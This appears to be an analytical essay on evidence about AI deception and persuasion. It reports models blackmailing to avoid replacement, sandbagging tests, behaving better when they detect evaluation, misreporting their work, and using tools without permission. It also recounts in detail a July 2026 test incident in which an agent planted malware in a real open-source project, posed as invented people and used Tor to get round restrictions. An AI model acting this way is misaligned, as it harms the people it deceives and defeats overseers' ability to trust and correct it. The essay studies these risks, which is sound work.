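| A game with hidden roles | It plays a secret saboteur while the other players try to work out who the saboteur is | Capability, because the rules call for lying |

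An agent that admits failing the security check may be honest or may not have thought of lying, and one that does badly on the password task may be hiding its skill. Few developers' tests cover everything. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares companies' tests, notes that Google DeepMind's tests focused on capability and left out propensity.

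### Scenarios in which lying would help

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran the best-known early scenarios. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues put six models into six settings. They usually gave the model a goal, told it to pursue that goal at all costs, and left files for it to find showing that its developers wanted something else. Five of the six models schemed in at least one setting. In one setting, a model about to take an arithmetic test read that its developers would remove some of its ability if it scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which normally answered 99% of the questions correctly, scored 34%.

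OpenAI's o1 lied most persistently. After scheming, it kept up the deception in its answers to more than 85% of follow-up questions. *Lessons from a Chimp* objects that such models are only following instructions. That objection applies to much of this evidence, because the researchers' phrase "at all costs" is a strong hint. But some models still schemed, though less often, when the researchers left the phrase out.

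Apollo and OpenAI later tried to train the behaviour away. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) counts covert actions, such as withholding information the user would want. Training cut the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. It also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the test.

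Longer scenarios leave more room for improvised lies. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tries to make as much money as possible. *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than earlier models, partly by lying and fixing prices. It promised a customer a refund, then debated whether to pay the $3.50, since "every dollar counts". The model pursued the aim it had been given, but by means that most shop owners would not want. The result shows that the model was willing to cheat people out of small sums, but because the customer was simulated, it doesn't show how long real customers would have put up with it.

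### The blackmail scenarios

In the most famous of these tests, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email. The model read that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left it few ways to avoid being replaced other than blackmail. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The study covered 16 models from several developers, and most resorted to blackmail at least sometimes.

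These percentages don't show how often a threat would work, because no real executive had to decide anything. The threats were also fairly crude manipulation. The experimenters had left the fictional executive's secret in the inbox, so finding it took little insight, and a written threat gives him evidence to show the security team.

Unlike most lies, though, blackmail gives the target a reason to keep quiet. Our engineer might tell nobody about a threat to reveal something that would end her marriage, whereas she would readily tell her colleagues about a false claim of approval. In the earlier formula, *s*/(*s* + *d*), a threat that was unlikely to succeed could still be worth making if it kept *d*, the chance of exposure, very low. We can't tell from the scenario how low *d* would be.

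In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran similar simulations on at least 14 newer models from six developers, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic distinguishes harmful compliance, in which a model does something harmful because a user asked, from agentic misalignment, in which it acts on its own motivations, as an early misaligned system would. Anthropic was looking for such failures, so their frequency in these simulations is a poor guide to their frequency in ordinary use.

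### Tests of the skills needed for hiding

Google DeepMind has separately tested situational awareness and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. It has argued that a model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm through sabotage.

In one stealth test, the model acts as a customer-support agent that can close more tickets by breaking the rules. A separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the model scores highest if it understands when it can cheat. In a test of situational awareness, the model has to write something longer than its settings allow, so it can succeed only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

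In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational-awareness challenges (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Three months later, the next version succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but its performance on stealth was about the same (*Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026).

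One ability improved quickly while the other hardly moved. If that pattern held more widely, models might recognise that they were being watched some time before they could do anything about it, and until then they would have good reason to behave. But the three challenges concern limits and settings, which is very different from judging whether an engineer is suspicious. The February scores are also getting old, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an October card for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

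Outside testers examined whether an early version of Gemini 3 Pro would deceive users or developers about what it had done, and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding. The model was willing to lie but couldn't get away with much, which is close to the crude deceiver that the sordid stumble predicts.

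That reassurance depends on the scores reflecting the models' real ability. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) similarly relied on its models' weak ability to deceive people on complex tasks, but added that Anthropic was not highly confident it had drawn out their full ability. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was still failing Anthropic's tests of underhanded work. Mowshowitz jokes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, his review of the results, that a properly underhanded model would also fail them. The possibility is serious because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already failed an arithmetic test on purpose in 2024. Deliberate failure is a less plausible explanation, though, if a model would have to fail on purpose in every test, under every set of instructions, without its reasoning ever revealing it.

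AI has clearly succeeded at this kind of task at least once. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.3-Codex escaped the monitoring that had caught it and completed its mission. A mistake in the test helped the model, and the test called for an attack, so the result is evidence of what the model can do rather than what it tends to do.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a separate tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of that version, calls the definition vague and says it is unclear which tests would determine whether a model had reached the level.

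### Games with hidden roles

In the video game *Among Us*, most players are crew members doing jobs on a spaceship, and a few are impostors who secretly kill them. The players meet to discuss who might be an impostor and vote on whom to throw out. In *Among Us: A Sandbox for Measuring and Detecting Agentic Deception*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game and had 18 language models play it.

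Each model received two Elo ratings, one for games played as an impostor and one for games played as a crew member. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. Models that had gone through a lot of reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

The crew rating reflects more than lie detection, because a crew can also win by finishing its jobs. The players being deceived were also language models, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. Still, the result matters for monitoring, since many developers use one model to check another's work. If a model is better at lying than at detecting lies, a second copy of it may miss some of the first copy's lies.

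A model that is poor at spotting suspicious stories may also lie crudely, because it might not notice when its own story would look suspicious to other people. But a model could be better at lying than at detecting lies, since an impostor in the game knows exactly which facts it has to hide, whereas a crew member has to suspect everyone.

These games test whether a model can keep up a false identity, which no persuasion trial did. But as in the AI-box role-plays, the games are short, the players are on their guard, and an impostor who is thrown out can play again. People would be less suspicious of an AI agent at work, but it might have to keep up its deception for months.

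### Whether models would sabotage safety research

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how models tend to behave in a setting where an early misaligned system could do lasting damage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company. The models were GPT-5 and three from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

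In each scenario the assistant had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model. It might write training examples to make that model less inclined to preserve itself. Sometimes the model being changed was the assistant itself. If the assistant did the work slightly badly, which nobody suggested it should do, the model would change less or end up closer to the assistant's own values.

Another language model played the users and made up the results of the assistant's actions. If the assistant refused or said that the situation looked like a test, this model could go back and try a different approach.

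AISI found no sabotage. An automated judge flagged some cases, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, typically when the research would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. Refusing is nearly the opposite of scheming, because a schemer would accept the work and deliberately do it badly, while a model that objects shows its overseers something about its values.

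Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or when some other trigger occurs. They could read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, which makes an undetected plan less likely in those models, but they couldn't read GPT-5's.

The finding may not extend to later models. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research. The essay calls this one of several "sparks of scheming", meaning pieces of the relevant reasoning or behaviour that don't yet amount to full scheming. It also argues that the motives in such cases are often benevolent. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 worried that dishonest shortcuts could corrupt its future training. Even if the motive is benevolent, covert underperformance leaves the developer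 with bad research that it believes is good.

### Evaluation awareness

The model may realise it is being tested, which is a weakness of every test so far. In AISI's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without a chain of thought and 36.3% when it used one. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. So a monitor that saw only the final answers would probably miss some of these suspicions, though a model that reasons at length also has more opportunities to mention one. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it anywhere.

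More realistic simulations make tests harder for models to recognise, but only up to a point. AISI built its scenarios to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and compared them with records of its own staff using that product. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model could tell the simulation from the real records only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, possibly because few real users ask an assistant to help retrain its own replacement.

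Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be useful when an agent suspects a trap. If the agent can't tell a planted password from a real one left unguarded by mistake, it should suspect a trap in both cases and behave well in both.

There are two ways in which awareness could distort the results:

- The model holds back because it thinks someone is watching, so the test makes it look better than it is.
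- The model plays along because it takes the scene for fiction, so the test makes it look worse.

When Lynch and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those in which its output described it as a test. This suggests that the model wasn't just playing along with a story. The scenario seems especially likely to invite that, because it has an affair, a deadline and a villain, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers could predict what usually comes next.

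With those two rates, a model's overall blackmail rate could be very misleading. If the model believed that four in five runs were tests, it would blackmail someone in about 16% of all runs, less than a third of its rate when it thought the situation was real. This assumes that the belief caused the difference, which the experiment can't establish because the researchers didn't control what the model believed.

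A more direct method is to tell the model that it's being tested and see what changes. If misconduct rises, the model was probably playing along, and if it falls, the model was probably holding back. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this on two of Anthropic's models in a programming task that made cheating easy. Adding one line, which described the task as part of a test of agents' behaviour, had these effects:

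| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model seems to hold back when it thinks someone is checking, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and wasn't designed as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the comparison uses a single task. The model may also have taken the added line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, in which case it was following an instruction rather than hiding anything. OpenAI has described a similar tendency in its own newer models, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

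Holding back during tests is probably the most important change in the test results for the question of skill. Bostrom expected exactly this from a system capable of a treacherous turn. It doesn't require a long-term plan, because training that penalises cheating only where graders can see it would produce the same pattern. But it does mean that a system can be good at one part of judging when to act without being good at anything else on the list of five abilities.

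OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by using real conversations. It takes chats that users had with an earlier model and has the new model write the replies, so there is no invented scenario for it to recognise. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

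Cases that rare are easy to miss in testing. A tester who ran 300 independent tasks would have a 47% chance of seeing none, but a company whose engineers gave the model 10,000 tasks a week would have about 25 cases a week.

### Where the newest models stand

When recent models deceive, it is mostly about their own work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the hard parts, then wrote reports that made the job look finished. AI reviewers often believed these reports, in a few cases even when told to look for that kind of cheating.

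The researcher had not seen the models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. This mixture of skill and crudeness fits the argument about training on approval better than it fits scheming. A model that had learned to make its work look good would have had plenty of practice at writing convincing reports, but much less at hiding shortcomings when asked about them directly.

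In one test described in Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer to a problem in a place where it wasn't supposed to look. It didn't admit this, and gave its result a believable margin of error. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation referred to cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability". If the translation is right, the lie was deliberate. Somebody reading only the answer would have had little reason to doubt it. Anthropic says such cover-ups were extremely rare, and it is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no hidden goal.

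OpenAI gave the clearest sign that developers take this seriously on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised; Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that it would use outside tools and services without asking permission.

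Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. An agent like this might fix the engineer's bug by sending her code to an unapproved outside service, then leave the service out of its report.

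OpenAI's own testers caught the problem before release, so the model's accounts of its work can't have been good enough to fool people who were checking them. That doesn't show whether they would have fooled an ordinary user. OpenAI planned to look for the cause, keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. By 21 November it had published a system card, a developer's report on its tests, for two successors, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

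Fable 5.2's deception can be hard to detect. On peralice's full set of tests, it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. When the automated graders flagged some of Fable's runs, peralice, who studies cheating for a living, skimmed what the model had written and at first thought the graders must be faulty. In fact, the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference affected what the program did. Anyone who compared the explanation with the code could have found the lie.

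## Whether social skill matures before other skills

An early misaligned system would presumably use whichever of its skills worked best. It could get into the restricted machine by hacking it or by talking the engineer into handing over her password, and it would need only one of those skills. What the first serious attempts look like therefore depends partly on whether AI systems become good with people before or after they become good at technical work such as hacking and mathematics.

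### The case that it comes early

The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* quotes a prediction that Sam Altman posted on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have some very strange results. The prediction is weaker than it sounds, because an AI with superhuman general intelligence would presumably be superhuman at persuasion too. Persuasion could hardly come later, so the prediction mainly adds that the gap will be large. Altman also didn't compare persuasion with any other particular skill, so he could be right even if superhuman hacking arrived first.

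He gave no reasons in the post, but there are several. Language models learn from human writing, much of which is meant to persuade, including adverts, sermons, legal arguments and begging letters. Training on approval then rewards a model for pleasing its readers. A chatbot that can only type can already persuade, whereas hacking usually takes software, network access and a long series of steps that must all work. If a break-in takes 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it will succeed in about 36% of attempts. Persuasion can still work when one part fails, because someone who hears five arguments and finds one of them weak may still agree.

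Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in 2020 that persuasion doesn't require human-level general intelligence, so persuasion tools might become powerful before AI reaches that level. Some strategies work only after a lot of refinement on a particular kind of person. No human persuader has time to do this, but a company with records of millions of conversations might be able to. Kokotajlo still expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so the balance would shift only modestly. He thought even a modest shift would matter, because a society that reasons a little worse is also worse at noticing problems with AI.

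### The case that it comes late

When a model writes a program, a computer can test it in seconds, and the model can try again a million times. Software can check many mathematical answers this way too. Social skills are much harder to practise, because people answer slowly, expect payment and give unclear feedback.

Each conversation is fairly cheap. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and ordinary members of the public earned £12 an hour as persuaders. At that rate, 14 minutes of a listener's time would cost £2.80. But a developer learns very little from one conversation. If people's ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), a developer would need about 6,300 conversations with each of two models to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. One such comparison would cost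 roughly £35,000. An AI company can easily afford that, but it can't make thousands of these comparisons a day, as it can with programming exercises.

Written records also show only what people said and did, not what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Suppose most of the urgent emails in a company's archive came from senior managers and got quick replies. A model that learned from the archive might conclude that calling a request urgent gets it approved. But the managers' authority produced the quick replies, so the same words from an agent may make an engineer suspicious.

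Some early evidence supports this distinction between knowing about people and influencing them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes tests by Apollo Research in which GPT-4o answered questions about what people in short stories believed well, but did poorly on tasks that required it to exploit, maintain or create false beliefs in others. Those tests date from August 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

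### Substitutes for practising on people

An AI could practise on other AIs instead. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes two games that could provide this practice, although OpenAI used them as tests. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist, and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. The finished version of o1 got a payment in 27% of 1,000 conversations, but collected only 4% of the available money. In MakeMeSay, a model wins only if it gets its partner to say a secret word, such as "crate", and the partner can't guess the word afterwards.

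A developer could run thousands of games overnight in which a model tries to get a password from a simulated engineer, and each game would have a clear result. But the model would learn whatever worked on the simulated engineer, which might not work on a person. A chess program can usefully practise against itself because its copy follows the same rules as a human opponent, but a model playing an engineer might hand over a password when a real engineer would not.

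Developers also have a huge number of real users. If each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had one conversation a week, and one conversation in 10,000 ended with the user saying that the chatbot had changed their mind, OpenAI would get 80,000 examples a week. These would be useful for teaching a model to argue openly, but much less useful for teaching it to deceive, because people who believe a lie don't report it as one. Training could still reward the lie by accident, as it did with the false bookings. Altman seems to take such accidents seriously. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), he explained why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than intentional takeover.

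Perhaps a sufficiently intelligent system would need little practice with people. The evidence from 2024 was mixed. When people compared short political messages, they preferred o1's to GPT-4o's only 47.1% of the time, although o1 was the stronger reasoner. That version of GPT-4o had been trained on more data about users' preferences, which fits the idea that models learn persuasion from training on what users approve of, but OpenAI didn't test this explanation. In MakeMeSay, which tests whether a model can steer someone towards a hidden goal, o1 did about 20% better than GPT-4o, and OpenAI said that success appeared to rise with a model's intelligence. Reasoning may therefore help more with this kind of steering than with writing a convincing paragraph.

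*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also favours transfer, describing newer reasoning models as significantly better at persuasion and manipulation than previous generations. But developers change many things between generations, so this doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement.

### The early risk ratings

In 2024 persuasion seemed to be ahead of other skills. OpenAI had begun by rating each of four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical: hacking, persuasion, autonomy, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

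| Model | Persuasion | Hacking | Weapons | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Medium, narrowly | Low | Low | Low |
| o1 (December 2024) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini (early 2025) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

GPT-4o's articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which was enough for a medium rating on persuasion. The model solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges and failed all 100 trials of tasks that required it to gather resources and copy itself without help.

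These ratings probably exaggerate persuasion's lead, because a "medium" rating required more in hacking than in persuasion. In persuasion, it meant roughly that a model could write as convincingly as a person. In hacking, a model had to make a real advance in exploiting flaws in working systems, which most people can't do at all. A model of average human ability could therefore be rated medium for persuasion and low for hacking.

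Google's early tests provide less complete evidence. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the first Gemini models could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled when they had to explore and plan for longer. Without hints, the models were also generally unable to notice opportunities to change the computer systems they were running on. Google tested persuasion and deception in conversations with human participants, so those tests had the same practical drawback as training on people.

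OpenAI stopped rating persuasion on 15 April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would continue to study persuasion and address the risks through usage rules for its products and investigations of misuse.

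Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached the medium level for persuasion. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among its research categories, which cover dangers it doesn't yet track fully. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

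The new framework keeps the parts of social skill that matter most for an early misaligned system. One research category, long-range autonomy, includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another, undermining safeguards, includes deception. Dividing the risks this way is defensible, since getting a password from an engineer has little in common with swinging an election. But it ended a useful public record of persuasion results. The *o3 and o4-mini system card*, which covers the next models OpenAI released, reported on three tracked categories, and persuasion wasn't one of them.

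Persuasion would quite possibly have reached the high level by now. OpenAI said it rated o1 below that level partly because the model did not outperform top human writers. Newer models have beaten champion debaters in text conversations, which is a different comparison but at least as demanding.

### Hacking and mathematics since 2025

Hacking ability soon caught up. In December 2024, o1 solved 13% of the professional-level challenges. In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported a significant increase in hacking ability, though Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of Google's critical levels for hacking or deceptive alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that on 5 February 2026 the company treated a model as high-risk for hacking for the first time, as a precaution. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached the critical level on 1 September.

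OpenAI's 2025 definition of "Critical" is demanding. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

Mathematics advanced just as steeply. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the research organisation Epoch AI corrected the collection in between, but corrections alone could hardly explain such a large rise.

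Persuasion may still have reached the level of the best humans slightly before hacking did. Judging by the date of the follow-up, most of the policy conversations in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues took place around November 2025, about three months before OpenAI's first high rating for hacking. But the gap is small, and there is no common scale for comparing persuasion with hacking.

The dates therefore partly support both sides. AI systems reached an ordinary person's level of persuasion early, as the first case predicts. They then improved much more at hacking and mathematics, as one would expect if quick, automatic feedback matters. Kokotajlo's expectation of gradual progress looks about right so far, at least for persuasion.

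Another possible reason for the difference is that there is less room to improve at persuasion. In the expert trials, elite debaters with hours of preparation moved opinions only 3.6 points further than unprepared members of the public did. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Within each group, persuaders differed very little once the researchers had allowed for chance. In chess, by contrast, a world champion would beat an untrained player in practically every game.

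If the human range is this narrow, an AI could go from average to world-class with a fairly small improvement, and then gain little more. Persuasion would then be an early skill, but not an overwhelming one. However, we can't tell from single conversations about policy how much better a persuader could get when it has months, or wants something other than agreement.

### One conversation or many weeks

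*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists persuasion and deception as separate dangerous capabilities. Its examples of deception include making up believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect someone, and keeping track of what to withhold. Keeping track of what to withhold is easy for 14 minutes, but an agent that has to pose as a colleague for six weeks would spend most of its effort on it. So it makes more sense to ask separately when each ability matures.

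| Ability | Best current evidence | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing in one conversation | AI out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in text chats | Beyond the best humans tested, when it can write at full speed |
| Reading a particular person | Personal details added only 0.4 points to AI's effect on opinions, but a small model learned to pick out susceptible simulated users | Modest in short chats, and unmeasured over a long acquaintance |
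| Keeping a false identity consistent | Models play impostors in short games, and an agent invented people in July 2026 | Unclear, because nobody has tested it over weeks in a controlled trial |
| Avoiding notice | Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges, and the next version did about as well | Weak, unless the models were hiding their ability |
| Judging when to act | Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when a line in its instructions described the task as a test | Improving at recognising tests, with little evidence about choosing the right moment with people |

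Only the first row clearly supports "persuasion first", and AI wins there by making many checkable claims, which could be a handicap in the third row. At the AI's full-speed rate of about 37 checkable claims per conversation, an invented colleague would make about 1,100 in 30 conversations. The engineer might remember any of these claims, check it or repeat it to someone else.

The agent could write less, but it would then lose its lead over the best debaters. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, listeners rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. An agent that poses as a person would therefore have good reason to give up the longer replies that make it more persuasive than people. If the engineer knows the agent is an AI, it doesn't have this problem, because she already expects long, instant replies.

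Poor memory and planning also make long deceptions harder. In 2024, GPT-4o matched human writers at persuasion but failed every trial of the autonomy tasks. A model like that might have won an argument with the engineer, but it could hardly have managed a network of invented colleagues. This obstacle is shrinking as agents improve at long technical jobs, so the ability to sustain a deception may develop with technical skill or soon after it, rather than with persuasion.

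Feedback would remain scarce even then, because a developer can run many six-week deceptions at once but must wait six weeks to learn how any of them ended. Simulated colleagues could speed this up only if they became suspicious for the same reasons as real ones.

However, a system that could maintain a false identity for weeks might gain more influence than the trials suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. Until it can sustain such a deception, a misaligned agent with the skills in the table would probably do better to ask the engineer for one small, plausible favour under its own name and get the rest of what it wants by hacking.

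## An AI agent's attempt to manipulate software developers in July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI was running an AI agent whose task was to hack into a simulated computer network. The agent invented an engineer and used her to put pressure on real software developers. UK AISI disclosed the episode on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* calls this the first time the institute had seen deception this clear in the real world "without specific prompting".

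### The test

AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that resemble real ones. An agent has to find a protected piece of data, called a flag. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared a new range with an older one in 122 runs using seven models. Of these runs, 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI wanted to see the models at their most capable, so it gave the agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the model developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests. The public can't use the models in this configuration. AISI also didn't tell the agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

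Agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of the 122 runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Some of the actions didn't involve persuading anyone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six internet services and got past four tests meant to keep out bots. In another run, a Mythos 5 agent published its own login details so that agents in other runs could use the account. But most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent that kept pursuing the same plan.

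### A bug fix and two invented people

This agent searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and review one another's changes, for words connected with its task. It found myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. The program's developers had nothing to do with AISI, but a few coincidences led the agent to treat the program as part of the exercise. The agent decided on a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software to reach its users.

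Using an account called miraholt31, the agent proposed a change that looked like an ordinary crash fix but contained hidden malware. It needed approval from the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so it researched them, emailed both under invented names, and sent files through an online transfer service. It was trying to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. An executive quoted in SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* mentions that the agent signed off in Danish to be more convincing. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report, which shows that the agent also left a fake automated notice that the change had been approved, for the next AI agent to read.

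Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed the malware and posted a public warning. Reuters, which checked his account against archived messages and emails, reports that the agent replied as miraholt31 and insisted that the change was harmless. The agent also used an account it had created for Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to say that she had reviewed the code and seen no malware. According to a summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the comment would look like "independent feedback". The agent then posted as miraholt31 to thank Brandt for checking.

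Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. According to iTnews, the agent replaced its malware with a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed a mistake. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The creator of myNetwork eventually sided with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons".

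AISI found out separately, after its security monitoring flagged the agent's Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. The agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff who followed up the alert found the harmful contribution and stopped all the runs within an hour. The timeline covers about a day and a half.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. A suspicious member of the public had run the code in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that early versions of the malware could have compromised people who ran them. The last version depended on an address inside the test range and wouldn't have worked anywhere else.

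### How skilled the agent was

The agent's results differed a great deal across the five abilities.

| Ability | Signs of skill | Signs of crudeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing in one conversation | Its detailed replies made Demir doubt himself | It denied something that people could check in the code | Fair |
| Reading a particular person | It researched the maintainers before writing to them | It took real developers for characters in an exercise | Poor |
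| Keeping a false identity consistent | Demir believed he was dealing with a human | It had to keep this up for only a day and a half | Good, but barely tested |
| Avoiding notice | It disguised the malware and staggered its comments | Its use of Tor set off an alarm, and it argued in public | Poor |
| Judging when to act | It saw that an instant endorsement would look suspicious | It attacked a project that had nothing to do with its task | Very poor |

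Lena Brandt gave the agent a tactic that the persuasion trials didn't test. In those trials one AI talked to one person, but Demir had two apparently independent people telling him he was wrong. The tactic may not have been original. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher on supply-chain security, told Reuters that hackers had tried at least once before to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code, and a model could have read about it. But the planned delay suggests that the model understood why a second critic is persuasive and didn't just copy the idea.

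The agent's main lie was a poor choice because the code was public, so Demir could check it rather than decide which of three strangers sounded most trustworthy. He got help from Claude, a chatbot made by the same company as the model that was lying to him. This is encouraging, given the worry that a second adviser is little use if it is a copy of the first. However, Claude had no task that depended on the answer, which may matter more than who made it.

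The false identities worked best. Demir recognized the lie but thought a person was telling it. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he told Reuters. When a chatbot says something false under its own name, people often assume it has made a mistake. They expect human programmers to know what is in their own code, so the disguise made the lie look more malicious. It also hid the fact that a model was lying, and Demir thought he had caught an ordinary hacker until AISI contacted him. Without the network alert, his vigilance would have protected myNetwork's users but might not have revealed to anyone that a model was deceiving people.

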